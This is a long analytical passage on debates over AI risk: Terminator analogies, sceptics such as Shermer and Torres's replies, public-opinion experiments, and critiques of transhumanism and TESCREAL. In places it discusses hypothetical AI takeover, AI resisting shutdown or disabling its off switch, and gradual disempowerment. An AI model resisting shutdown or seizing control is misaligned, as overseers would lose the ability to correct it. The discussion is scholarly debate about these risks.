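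Yudkowsky also argued that starting from a film skips most of the work of singling out a future to consider. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so singling out one future from about a thousand takes ten bits, and a film provides none. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has already singled one out without that evidence. Starting there also shifts the discussion towards robot armies and who would win, and away from the many ways of designing an AI. Yudkowsky wrote that making everyone start by refuting *Terminator* would be a good way to corrupt the debate.

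Yudkowsky was writing mainly about people who let films shape their expectations, but his argument applies equally to anyone who rejects a forecast because it reminds them of a film. If a story carries no information about the future, a forecast is neither more nor less likely for resembling it. Stories can still suggest possibilities, but someone must then argue for them separately, as Wiener did when he used the sorcerer's apprentice. Jim Fehlinger, quoted in the blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), complained that "hard-core futurists" were now rejecting all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. The blogger took him to mean Yudkowsky among others, but Yudkowsky's essay objects only to using fiction as evidence or as a starting point.

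### Famous warnings and pictures of robots

Warnings about superintelligence reached a much larger audience in 2014. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Bill Gates said he was concerned too. *Apocalypse A.I.* (Shermer, 2017), a sceptical column for *Scientific American*, quotes all three remarks, none of which mentions a robot or a film.

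In a 2018 interview with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, quotes this complaint alongside a 2021 remark by Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, who thought that science fiction had damaged work on the problem. Piper said that people who imagine robots that loathe humanity and come for it with guns will find the idea ridiculous and dismiss the real concern with it.

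Some AI researchers complained instead that the films made people too afraid. A BBC article from the time of a later *Terminator* film compared their influence to that of *Jaws* on opinions about sharks. It quoted Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, who said that the all-powerful AI of such films was "not going to happen". The article explained that AI systems could play board games and recognise faces but were a long way from controlling a body. Yglesias (2022), in *The case for Terminator analogies*, replied that Skynet does its damage by launching missiles, which doesn't require a body.

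The comparison with *Jaws* also assumes what it is supposed to show. Scientists can say that *Jaws* exaggerates the danger from sharks because they have records of real attacks. No such records exist for superintelligence, so nobody can check in the same way whether fear of it is exaggerated.

The contrast with robot armies has also been useful to politicians. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes a US congressman who justified light regulation by saying that the potential harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots". Butterick agrees that such an army is outlandish, because humanoid soldiers would be a complicated and expensive way for a machine to fight. But this rules out only the soldiers, since a machine that chose its means by cost would use something cheaper.

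### Shermer's case and Torres's reply

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a more substantial case. His 2017 column begins with a list, taken from the electrical engineering professor Alan Winfield, of events that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. People must build an AI equal to a human, the AI must come to understand how it works, make itself superintelligent, and start to consume resources, and people must fail to shut it down.

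The same arithmetic makes Skynet's story unlikely. It is correct, but Winfield's conclusion that the risk is "improbable" depends on the odds of each step, not on the number of steps. If each of the five conditions has an even chance, the chance of all five is 3 per cent. It rises to 33 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance, and to 59 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. The list also describes only one route to disaster and leaves out gradual disempowerment.

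Shermer next argued that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, had suggested that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu had compared worrying about AI to fearing overpopulation on Mars before anyone had landed there. Shermer's argument was stronger in 2017 than after the release of ChatGPT, whose sudden arrival and abilities shocked many people. It also assumes that people who notice a problem will be able and willing to act, which is much of what Wiener and Kaczynski had disputed.

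The column's other two arguments concern motives. Shermer quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who argued that a machine that wants things will face rewards and punishments, including punishments from humans, and so would have to learn morality. But punishment alone could teach a system to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well.

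In a longer article for *Skeptic*, Shermer argued that fears of runaway AI go beyond Frankenstein's monster and Skynet but are still versions of one of the oldest myths, in which people play God with their technologies and lose control. He listed them with earlier warnings, including those about nuclear war, overpopulation, pandemics and asteroid strikes. In the column, he wrote that no such prediction of apocalypse had ever come true.

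That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Every surviving civilisation will find a rate of zero, however great its risks have been. Shermer's list also includes both fears with little basis and real dangers that people have so far avoided or reduced. The record gives good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom on a particular date, but it does not show that dangers such as asteroid strikes are unreal.

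*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, answered the *Skeptic* article. Émile Torres, who writes about existential risk, pointed out that AI safety researchers constantly warn against treating a machine as if it had a human mind. Shermer's criticism therefore applies to the film, not to these researchers. Pinker had written that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He found this reassuring because intelligent machines need not want to dominate us, but Bostrom used the same idea to warn that they need not want to help us.

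Torres also rejected the claim that a machine needs feelings to do harm. A bulldozer can wreck a city if somebody wedges the throttle open, and a heat-seeking missile, like the one in Good's reply to the same objection, hits its target without emotion. The missile is the better example because it adjusts its course to reach a target, while the bulldozer only goes forward. Neither example shows that a machine would resist people who tried to stop it, so Torres needs the separate argument about shutdown to support that claim.

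Torres's own analogy for the danger is construction workers who destroy ant colonies. They do not hate the ants, but they are more powerful and want something else, and a superintelligence could treat people the same way. Torres argued that aligning its values with ours 90 per cent of the way might not be enough, just as dialling nine of ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like the person you wanted. This second analogy helps only if human values are more like a phone number than like a recipe, which usually produces an edible meal even with one wrong quantity. Torres does not show that they are.

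On the question of time, Torres repeated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, adding that cars cannot build better cars. Torres also argued that a simulated brain running a million times faster than a human one could do the work of an eight-year doctorate in under five minutes. The arithmetic is right (eight years contain about 250 million seconds), but it counts only thinking time. A doctoral student in biology also has to wait for cells to grow, which faster thinking does not speed up. Torres allowed that the risk might prove over-hyped, and objected mainly to Shermer's confidence that there was none.

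Shermer later stated the opposing view better, perhaps because of the exchange. In *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (Skeptic, 2024), he told readers to forget "the Hollywood version" with its malevolent robots, and explained that the pessimists expect an amoral machine to destroy us inadvertently. He still thought they were wrong, and gave seven reasons. One is Pinker's argument that the scenario refutes itself, because it requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what we meant.

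The second half of this argument doesn't address the usual worry, that a machine may understand us well and still pursue another goal. The first half is a real challenge, and the answer depends on how engineers and companies behave. Clever people have often released products after too little testing when a competitor was close behind, though seldom with so much at stake.

Other critics still called AI risk science fiction, but without a particular film in mind. An essay excerpted in RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) classes the paperclip maximiser among "the most extreme sci-fi speculations of AI doomsday" and objects to the assumption that a superintelligence will invariably turn evil. But Bostrom proposed the paperclip maximiser in a philosophical paper, specifically to describe a disaster without evil. The essay therefore uses "sci-fi" only as a judgement on the idea, not as a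 description of where it came from.

### A film as refutation and a film as cause

Some people who mention the film to dismiss the danger mean that the danger resembles a film and is therefore unreal. This fails for the reason Yudkowsky gives. Film-makers choose plots for excitement, so there is reason to distrust the exciting details, such as the long war that humans win. But they often base those plots on real dangers. The 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, for example, are about objects from space on course to hit the Earth, and such objects exist.

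The better objection is that if people fear AI because they grew up with *Terminator*, they would fear it whether or not the danger were real, so their fear is poor evidence of danger. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and then learn that a thoughtful friend is afraid of it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that your friend would be afraid if the danger is real, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not, your estimate should rise to 25 per cent. If films would have made your friend equally likely to be afraid in both cases, it should stay at 10 per cent.

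The estimate never falls below 10 per cent in this example. Showing that a belief comes from a film removes one reason to accept it but gives no reason to think it false. It also doesn't affect the arguments for the belief. The calculation in which a system scores higher by disabling its off switch is right or wrong regardless of which films its author watched. The objection is strongest against estimates that rest on personal judgement, such as those of extinction risk that Leslie and Bostrom gave around the turn of the century.

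Shermer has suggested that a belief of this kind could survive among experts because clever and educated people are sometimes better than others at rationalising what they believe for poor reasons (Lifeboat Foundation, *Why Pessimistic Predictions For Future of AI May be More Hype*). That may be true, but it would also apply to sceptics, who are clever and educated too. If Piper is right that the films make the subject look silly, then some of the disbelief comes from the films and is poor evidence that AI is safe.

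Whether fiction caused the experts' fears is a historical question. *The Terminator* cannot have influenced Wiener or Good, who wrote about twenty years before it. But Turing cited *Erewhon*, Wiener defended Butler, and Vinge wrote science fiction himself, so older stories had a place in their thinking. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba argues more broadly that science fiction has fed speculation about AI among the people who build it. Novelists have inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, and some universities use science fiction to introduce students to AI. Grba thinks this influence can make certain ideas attractive and familiar whether or not they are valid, at the expense of alternatives.

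Grba's paper is a critical survey and does not measure how many researchers took a particular belief from a story. If novels made superintelligence seem plausible to people who fear it, they also made it seem achievable to people who want to build it. Grba accepts this, and he is at least as critical of the utopian speculations as of the frightening ones. His stronger objection to Bostrom, which does not depend on fiction, is that Bostrom describes what a superintelligence might do but takes for granted that one could arise.

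### What studies of opinion have found

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have provided the best test of the films' influence on the public. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of scaremongering with images from popular culture. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (quoted in ICDS 2018) was struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence this debate, and wondered whether people would fear such weapons if Cameron had never made the films. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter studied this influence directly by interviewing leading campaigners and attending their events.

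The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young then ran an experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they had the films in mind when asked about the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

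Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the link was stronger if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most dedicated viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves, more than the campaigners' language, explain why so many Americans oppose them.

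This result counts against the idea that simply mentioning *Terminator* frightens the public, but the experiment could easily miss a small effect. With 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly split. A reminder is also much weaker than decades of exposure, and nearly everyone in both halves had probably met the Terminator already. The link with heavy viewing could arise because people who dislike autonomous weapons for other reasons also enjoy science fiction. A weapon that picks its own targets also differs from a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

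Fiction can change attitudes in other settings. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reported three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce trust in politics. The effects of fiction are hard to guess, so anyone who blames the *Terminator* films for a particular belief has to test their effect on that belief.

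In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
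| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

*Terminator* belongs in the last row because its military hopes to gain power from machines that then revolt. The first three hopes are close to what transhumanists promise, and the matching fears are close to those of McKibben and other critics of transhumanism. A debate that begins with Skynet can easily leave out those hopes and fears. Cave and Dihal's count shows which stories are available to people, but it does not measure whether people believe them.

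The Royal Society, which published findings from four workshops on such narratives in 2017 and 2018, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines to Homer's *Iliad*. This supports Shermer's point that the myth is old, but the age of a fear is no reason to think the danger unreal. People feared plague, for example, for centuries before anyone knew about bacteria.

### Skynet as a charismatic threat

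Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, give the most careful version of the complaint that the film distorts judgement. They accept that superintelligence is possible, perhaps soon, and that a hostile one would be very bad for us. They ask how much we should worry about it.

They take the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whom people treat as having superhuman powers, and apply it to threats. Animals also differ in charisma, since people care a great deal about Siberian tigers and hardly at all about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Similarly, Skynet is a more charismatic threat than climate change. This matters because, according to the psychologist Elke Weber, each person has a "finite pool of worry". More worry about Skynet would leave less for climate change, pandemics,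 or the effects of AI on jobs and energy use.

Agar and Vilaça then distinguish two kinds of cause that might make people worry more about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a paper showing that a dangerous fungus has begun to infect mice. An extrinsic cause, such as a popular television series about a fungus that wipes out humanity, brings no new evidence. They think ChatGPT's achievements were an intrinsic cause for worrying a bit more about superintelligence, but suspect that part of the increase in worry since then came from *The Terminator*. When Musk discussed superintelligence with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in 2023, Skynet came up at once.

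The distinction is useful, but it does not show that people worry too much. Suppose worry about superintelligence rises from 2 units to 10, with new evidence justifying 3 of the added units and the film causing the other 5. Whether 10 is excessive depends on whether 2 was the right level. If it should have been 7, the film has corrected an error. Agar and Vilaça accept that *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) usefully raised concern about climate change in this way, despite its bad science. They acknowledge that they offer no estimate of how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so their conclusion that the film makes us worry too much is a conjecture.

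At one point the plot misleads them too. They argue that present language models are far from Skynet, partly because America's nuclear launch codes are very unlikely to appear in text from Reddit or Wikipedia. But Skynet doesn't steal any codes in the second film, because the government gives it control of strategic defence. A real system could also do great harm without nuclear weapons, so showing that one detail of the story is unlikely does little to weaken the general claim.

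Their worry about neglected dangers is more persuasive, and it applies to the military too. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) draws attention to uses of AI that look mundane next to a robot soldier, such as processing data and supporting decisions. The technology company Palantir had claimed that its software was informing the choice of targets in Ukraine. People who expect dangerous AI to look like the Terminator may overlook software that ranks targets.

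### The case for the comparison

By 2022 some people who took AI risk seriously had tired of denying the resemblance. The blogger skluug argued that the danger rests on two plausible claims, that we may build AI more powerful than ourselves and that it may not share our goals. These are also the film's premises. In skluug's view, advocates who insist the risk is nothing like *Terminator*, and then describe machines that exterminate humanity, will only confuse people or seem evasive.

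The journalist Matthew Yglesias took up this argument a month later. He wrote that the part of the story that matters happens almost entirely off screen and has nothing to do with Arnold Schwarzenegger. He based his case on the second film, in which Skynet resists being switched off. Neither this resistance nor Skynet's motive in the first film requires the hatred that Piper and Harris had objected to, so the defenders know the films better on this point than the critics do.

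Yglesias also found the politics realistic. Sarah Connor thinks she can prevent the disaster by destroying one research programme, but in the third film she learns that she only delayed it. Yglesias concluded that people need a technical way to make such systems safe, because rival armies would go on building them. Like Vinge, he did not examine whether the rivals could agree to stop.

AI risk differs from the film in other ways. skluug conceded that the film barely portrays superintelligence, and suggested that the real risk might be "worse than Terminator". Not all researchers expect one system to take over suddenly. When the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the film, he relied on two scenarios by the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano replied that one of them was more like *Terminator* than the article implied, because the influence its machines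 seek includes control of the military.

The film fairly illustrates one kind of theory about AI risk. Yglesias mostly uses it as an illustration, and recommends Bostrom's book to anyone who wants the argument. skluug sometimes treats it as evidence, as when he writes that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so. But people also tell stories about ghosts, so the existence of such stories doesn't show that the danger is real.

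It is less clear whether the comparison would persuade anyone, and Yglesias admitted that he did not know how much public awareness mattered. Young and Carpenter's experiment suggests that mentioning killer robots changes few minds, which weakens the case both for using the film and for blaming it. As evidence that films can help, skluug cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for tracking asteroids. But Ord also credits news coverage of a comet that had recently struck Jupiter.

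## The charge that transhumanists accept the replacement of humans, 1988–2026

Some critics of transhumanism fear that there are people who want machines to inherit the Earth, and that they will deliberately build humanity's successors and call it progress. No human character in the *Terminator* films wants this. Better safeguards would not prevent it, because the builders would intend the outcome. To support the charge, critics have to show that transhumanists want human replacement or would accept it, so they rely heavily on transhumanists' own writings.

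### Moravec's heirs and Weizenbaum's objection

The best-known text that the critics draw on is *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He treats intelligent machines as humanity's heirs, who will take over from biological people much as children take over from their parents. In a passage that Rasmus quotes in a review, he predicts a "postbiological or even supernatural" future rather than oblivion. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalled that he had expected ten-thousand-dollar personal computers to reach humanlike performance within forty years, or by about 2028. Joy used Moravec's forecasts as a warning, though they did not alarm Moravec himself.

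Moravec was calm about machines replacing humans partly because he thought people might become machines themselves. He held that a person is essentially a pattern of information, so a robot with a copy of someone's mind would be that person in a better body. If he was right, the human species could disappear without anyone dying, but if the copy is not the same person, the process would kill everyone and leave machines with their memories. Some disagreements about replacement are therefore about personal identity rather than whether human lives matter.

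Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought *Mind Children* was dangerous even if its forecasts never came true. Pörksen (2023), *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the English text of a 1998 interview in which he was asked whether we should fear becoming the pets of superior robots. He said no, because such machines could come only after many more generations. But he thought we should take the ideas seriously, because they were already changing how people saw themselves.

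Weizenbaum's example is Marvin Minsky's remark that the brain is merely a "meat machine". He points out that English distinguishes living flesh from dead meat, which can be fried or burned, while German has one word for both. He compares such language with the Nazi description of Jews as vermin, which helped to legitimise mass murder. He argues that machine metaphors also destroy reverence for human beings and make their possible end seem bearable. He had accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". When Pörksen questions the analogy, Weizenbaum, who had fled Germany as a Jewish child, answers that his history naturally led him to it.

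The analogy is weak in one respect. The Nazis used the word "vermin" to set their victims apart from themselves, but someone who calls the brain a machine is describing his own brain too. A mechanical account of the body also doesn't usually make people care less about it. A surgeon can think of the heart as a pump and still work all night to save a patient. Weizenbaum's narrower claim, that such language makes the end of humanity seem bearable, is more persuasive because Moravec did describe that end as nothing to regret.

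Weizenbaum also rejected the usual humanist defence, which lists things that computers cannot do. He thought it judged human beings by comparison with machines. A person whose dignity depends on beating a computer at chess loses that dignity when the program improves. This objection has held up better than his forecast of many generations because it does not depend on what machines can do.

### De Garis's war over the machines

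Hugo de Garis, who led projects to build artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China, expected people to fight over replacement before it happened. He wrote an early version of this forecast in May 1989 and published it as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine far more intelligent than any person. He expanded the idea in a book manuscript, *The Artilect War* (2001). In a later conference paper with the same title, he predicted artilects with trillions of trillions of times human mental capacity. He thought the question of whether to build them would dominate world politics later this century and divide humanity into three camps. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, "Terrans" want to stop them, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

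In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, the war starts because Terrans fear that artilects might one day regard people as pests and exterminate them. If the Cosmists insist on building the machines, the Terrans will try to exterminate the Cosmists first, to save the species. The Cosmists will foresee this and arm themselves. About 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, and de Garis expected the weapons of the twenty-first to kill billions, which he called "gigadeath". In his forecast, humans start the fighting, possibly before any artilect exists, although the question in the title of the interview page *Hugo de Garis on AI* is whether we are building gods or Terminators.

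If Terrans think that artilects have a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people, they would expect building them to kill 80 million on average. Killing a few million Cosmists would then seem to save lives. But this reasoning holds only if the killing would stop the project and nothing less violent would. Laws, treaties and control of the necessary equipment might also stop it, and a war could push both sides to build intelligent weapons sooner. De Garis shows how people could persuade themselves to commit a massacre, but predicting a war requires some reason to think that all the other measures will fail.

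Unusually for a supporter of such machines, de Garis also admitted that they might end humanity and asked people to choose. In August 1997 the programmer Hal Finney told the Extropians mailing list about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney called the machines "arguably our replacements" and compared the forecast with Moravec's, in which AIs in space leave the Earth alone for a time. Transhumanists themselves therefore raised the idea of replacement, although Finney described the prospect without recommending it.

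### Rubin's "rhetoric of extinction"

In a 2006 essay for The New Atlantis, the political scientist Charles Rubin argued that even the friendlier books prepare readers to accept the end of humanity. He examined four and found in all of them what he called a "rhetoric of extinction". Ramez Naam's *More Than Human* surveys research on biological enhancement, and James Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg* makes a political case for transhumanism. Joel Garreau, a journalist, interviews advocates and critics in *Radical Evolution*, and Michael Chorost describes living with a cochlear implant, a computer that restored his hearing, in *Rebuilt*.

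According to Rubin, advocates of enhancement begin with disability because hardly anyone opposes helping the sick. Garreau, for example, tells of a director of the American military's research agency who promoted links between minds and machines partly because his daughter had cerebral palsy. Advocates then point out that the same techniques can improve healthy people. A device that lets the blind see could let others see infrared light. Next they argue that enhancement is a matter of individual choice, so nobody may forbid it, and finally that forbidding it would be useless because others would do it anyway.

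Rubin's best point is that the last two steps are hard to reconcile. Enhancement is supposed to be a free choice, but if competition makes it inevitable, people who refuse it may lose their jobs or influence. Garreau himself suggests that unenhanced "Naturals" should not expect much consideration from the "Enhanced". A society could gradually replace ordinary people in this way without anyone having voted for it.

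Rubin also argues that the books undermine themselves, because anyone who begins with illness assumes a norm of health, and that norm could justify refusing changes that go beyond it. Even Chorost, who is proud to be a cyborg, is happy to hear more like other people and does not complain that he cannot hear whales. But we can want to cure deafness because it makes life harder, without thinking that hearing should never be better than normal. Vaccines give people immunity that healthy bodies lack, and few object to them on that ground.

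The books' optimism is easier to criticise. Rubin finds no systematic account in Naam or Hughes of what bad people might do with enhancements. Naam praises controlling moods at the touch of a button but does not consider how a pimp could use an implant that switches on sexual desire, or how an army could use one that induces rage. Rubin remarks that "Death Camp Guard" is not among the several moral codes that Hughes imagines as settings for an artificial conscience.

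None of this shows that the four writers want humanity to die out. Rubin uses "extinction" for a future in which people have changed so much, or been so far displaced by those who have, that nothing recognisably human is left. In *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008), he makes the more careful claim that transhumanists' belief in diversity is "perfectly consistent with human extinction". This is true if diversity only means letting everyone choose, since everyone might choose to stop being human. But someone who values variety for its own sake has a reason to want ordinary humans to remain.

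The same chapter answers the claim that restraint is useless. In 2005 Kurzweil joined Joy, his old opponent, in condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Rubin takes this as a sign that the arms-race argument proves too much, since even a leading ally of the movement did not think all knowledge should circulate just because somebody would eventually obtain it.

### Torres, from reluctant transhumanist to critic

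Émile Torres, who defended warnings about superintelligence against Shermer in 2017, began as a pessimistic transhumanist. In December 2009, under the name Philippe Verdoux, Torres published *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Torres summarised the paper the same month in *Rational Capitulationism*, a post that now appears under the name Phil Torres.

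Verdoux's paper accepts much of the Terminator argument. Bostrom had listed 23 categories of existential risk, nearly all of them created by technology, compared with one or two before 1945. Verdoux calculated that the number would have grown 12 to 23 times in a century, and suggested that new dangers might multiply until self-destruction was virtually certain. Technology also gets credit for solving problems that it created. Defensive nanomachines that stopped grey goo, for example, would restore roughly the safety people had before grey goo was possible.

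The number of risk categories is a poor measure of danger. Dividing engineered diseases into five categories would add four to the total without making anyone less safe. Verdoux acknowledged that more categories need not mean a higher probability, and in the shorter post Torres admitted that he had focused on new risks and left out the defences that might grow with them.

Verdoux nevertheless supported transhumanism, because the alternatives seemed worse. Banning whole technologies would drive the work to amateurs in secret laboratories. Allowing the technologies but forbidding their use on people, as Fukuyama wanted, would have the same problem, and the weapons would still exist. A return to hunting and gathering would require the collapse of a society that feeds billions. If transhumanism carried a 30 per cent chance of self-destruction and a ban carried 40 per cent, transhumanism would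 be the better choice, however frightening 30 per cent may be.

Joy had also argued by elimination, but he settled on relinquishment, which Verdoux rejected. Such an argument depends on good estimates of the rejected options, and neither writer had numbers for them. Torres called the endorsement tentative.

By 2023 Torres had reversed it. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping bodies of thought:

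- transhumanism;
- extropianism, the libertarian transhumanism of Max More's circle;
- singularitarianism;
- cosmism, in a modern form that looks forward to spreading through space and merging with machines;
- rationalism, here meaning the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings;
- effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available;
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

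Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it inspires the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking. They place people who expect AGI to bring utopia and people who expect it to kill everyone in the same tradition. They argue that both groups treat AGI as the most important thing in the world and draw attention away from present harms such as biased software and environmental damage.

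Torres had already made the case to general readers in Truthdig in 2023. *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* separates the everyday meaning of "existential risk", that everyone dies, from Bostrom's wider one, which includes the loss of our long-term potential. For these thinkers, that may include filling the universe with 10^58 digital people. Torres argues that nobody should care about the wider meaning, because most people do not want that future and it has no obvious place for many of those now alive. Torres also gives an example of the harm that the pursuit of utopia already causes, citing Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour reading violent and abusive text to help build OpenAI's products.

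Torres still cared about extinction in the ordinary sense but had come to doubt that AGI could cause it. The proposed scenarios, such as mosquito-like robots or bacteria that strike everyone at once, seemed far-fetched to Torres. If defenders reply that a superintelligence could do things we cannot imagine, Torres answers that we then can't say anything useful about what it would do. This is a fair criticism of those scenarios, but it applies less to gradual disempowerment, which needs no sudden attack. Being unable to predict what a machine will do is also a weak reason to feel safe from it.

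The claim that the bundle drives the race is also hard to test. Transhumanist ideas inspired some founders of AI companies and institutes, but firms and governments have their own reasons to want capable machines and might well have raced to build them anyway.

### Whether staying human counts as a failure

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods based their criticism on Bostrom's definitions rather than his motives. In *Endgame Philosophy* (2021), a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they argue that he treats merely remaining human as an existential failure. He advises people to maximise the chance of an "okay outcome", but a civilisation that permanently stops short of the posthuman does not qualify. In a 2007 essay he described four futures for humanity: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. On their reading, only posthumanity is worth pursuing, so even a long and peaceful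 plateau counts as a failure.

Schuster and Woods also object to what the definition leaves out. Bostrom classes the genocide of a people as a local disaster, and he printed a graph of world population on which the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". Schuster and Woods answer that people who commit genocide try to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human, which comes close to Bostrom's idea of lost potential. They complain that scholars of existential risk have largely ignored research on preventing genocide.

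Their reading is accurate, but it does not establish the charge of replacement. Bostrom's definition requires that posthumans eventually exist, but a world in which both humans and posthumans flourished would satisfy it. Someone can reject the definition, which counts a permanent halt as a failure, without believing that Bostrom wants anyone replaced. Schuster and Woods also quote a similar definition by Phil Torres to show how common the view was in the field.

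In *Effective Altruism*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023), then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She cites a 2002 strategy paper in which Hughes urged transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and fairly distributed. She argues that transhumanists then disguised their projects as charity, first by promising to save lives and later by promising to prevent existential risks. She compares the second approach to inoculation, in which promoters admit a flaw early to protect the whole project from attack.

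Gleiberman shows that many people and goals carried over from 1990s transhumanism to effective altruism. Her evidence that those goals were disguised is weaker. Hughes may have recommended safety to win support, because he believed in it, or both. Bostrom warned of extinction in 2002, before effective altruism existed. Yudkowsky once wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible but now wants governments to stop it, which counts against the idea that his warnings are meant to promote it.

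She points to a calculation that helps explain how one outlook can produce both enthusiasm and alarm. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that we lose more than 10^29 possible lives for each second we delay colonising our part of the universe. A delay that makes extinction less likely can be worthwhile, although the estimate sounds like an argument for speed. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years. An even longer pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance by two points. Whether a believer wants to race or wait therefore depends on how great they think the danger is. Gebru and Torres are right that the two camps can share premises, but they recommend opposite things.

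### Replies to the charge

Hughes and Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL critique a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Transhumanists disagree about politics, and many effective altruists mainly want to help the poor. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that Torres treats the groups as a single movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the label highly polemical and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it.

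These replies weaken the claim that there is a single ideology, but not the smaller claim that the people involved share a social network, donors and books. People can share all of these and still disagree about a great deal. A critic can criticise a particular person's belief without using the acronym. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about how these ideas originated in eugenics, that history does not show that present transhumanists favour coercion or that their arguments fail. It is still a good reason to ask who would decide which human traits count as improvements.

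Hughes's own programme is hard to describe as replacement. In *Citizen Cyborg* he proposes basing citizenship on personhood instead of membership of the human species. Ordinary people would keep their rights and share them with other beings that qualify. He assumes that ordinary people will still exist, though his proposal does not explain how they would defend their rights against far more capable citizens.

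The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, defends transhumanism in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review of two critical books. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), Adam Kirsch groups transhumanists with radical environmentalists as people who look forward to a world without us. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's futurism. Ćirković says that Kirsch commits "Rubin's fallacy", the assumption that anyone who wants posthumans has given up on humans. He argues from biology that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones, since bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells and birds prospered alongside mammals. He also says that most living transhumanists do not consider the extinction of ordinary humanity necessary, unavoidable or desirable.

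His examples refute the claim that replacement follows automatically, but they show only that coexistence is possible, not that it is likely. Bacteria live in places and on foods that larger organisms do not use, whereas Moravec's robots would compete with people for energy and space. In the nearest precedent, every other human species died out, and ours may have contributed. Ćirković also allows that the future might contain nobody with our physical form, but says that our values could still survive. Readers who worry about human beings, and not only about human values, will see this as conceding part of the charge.

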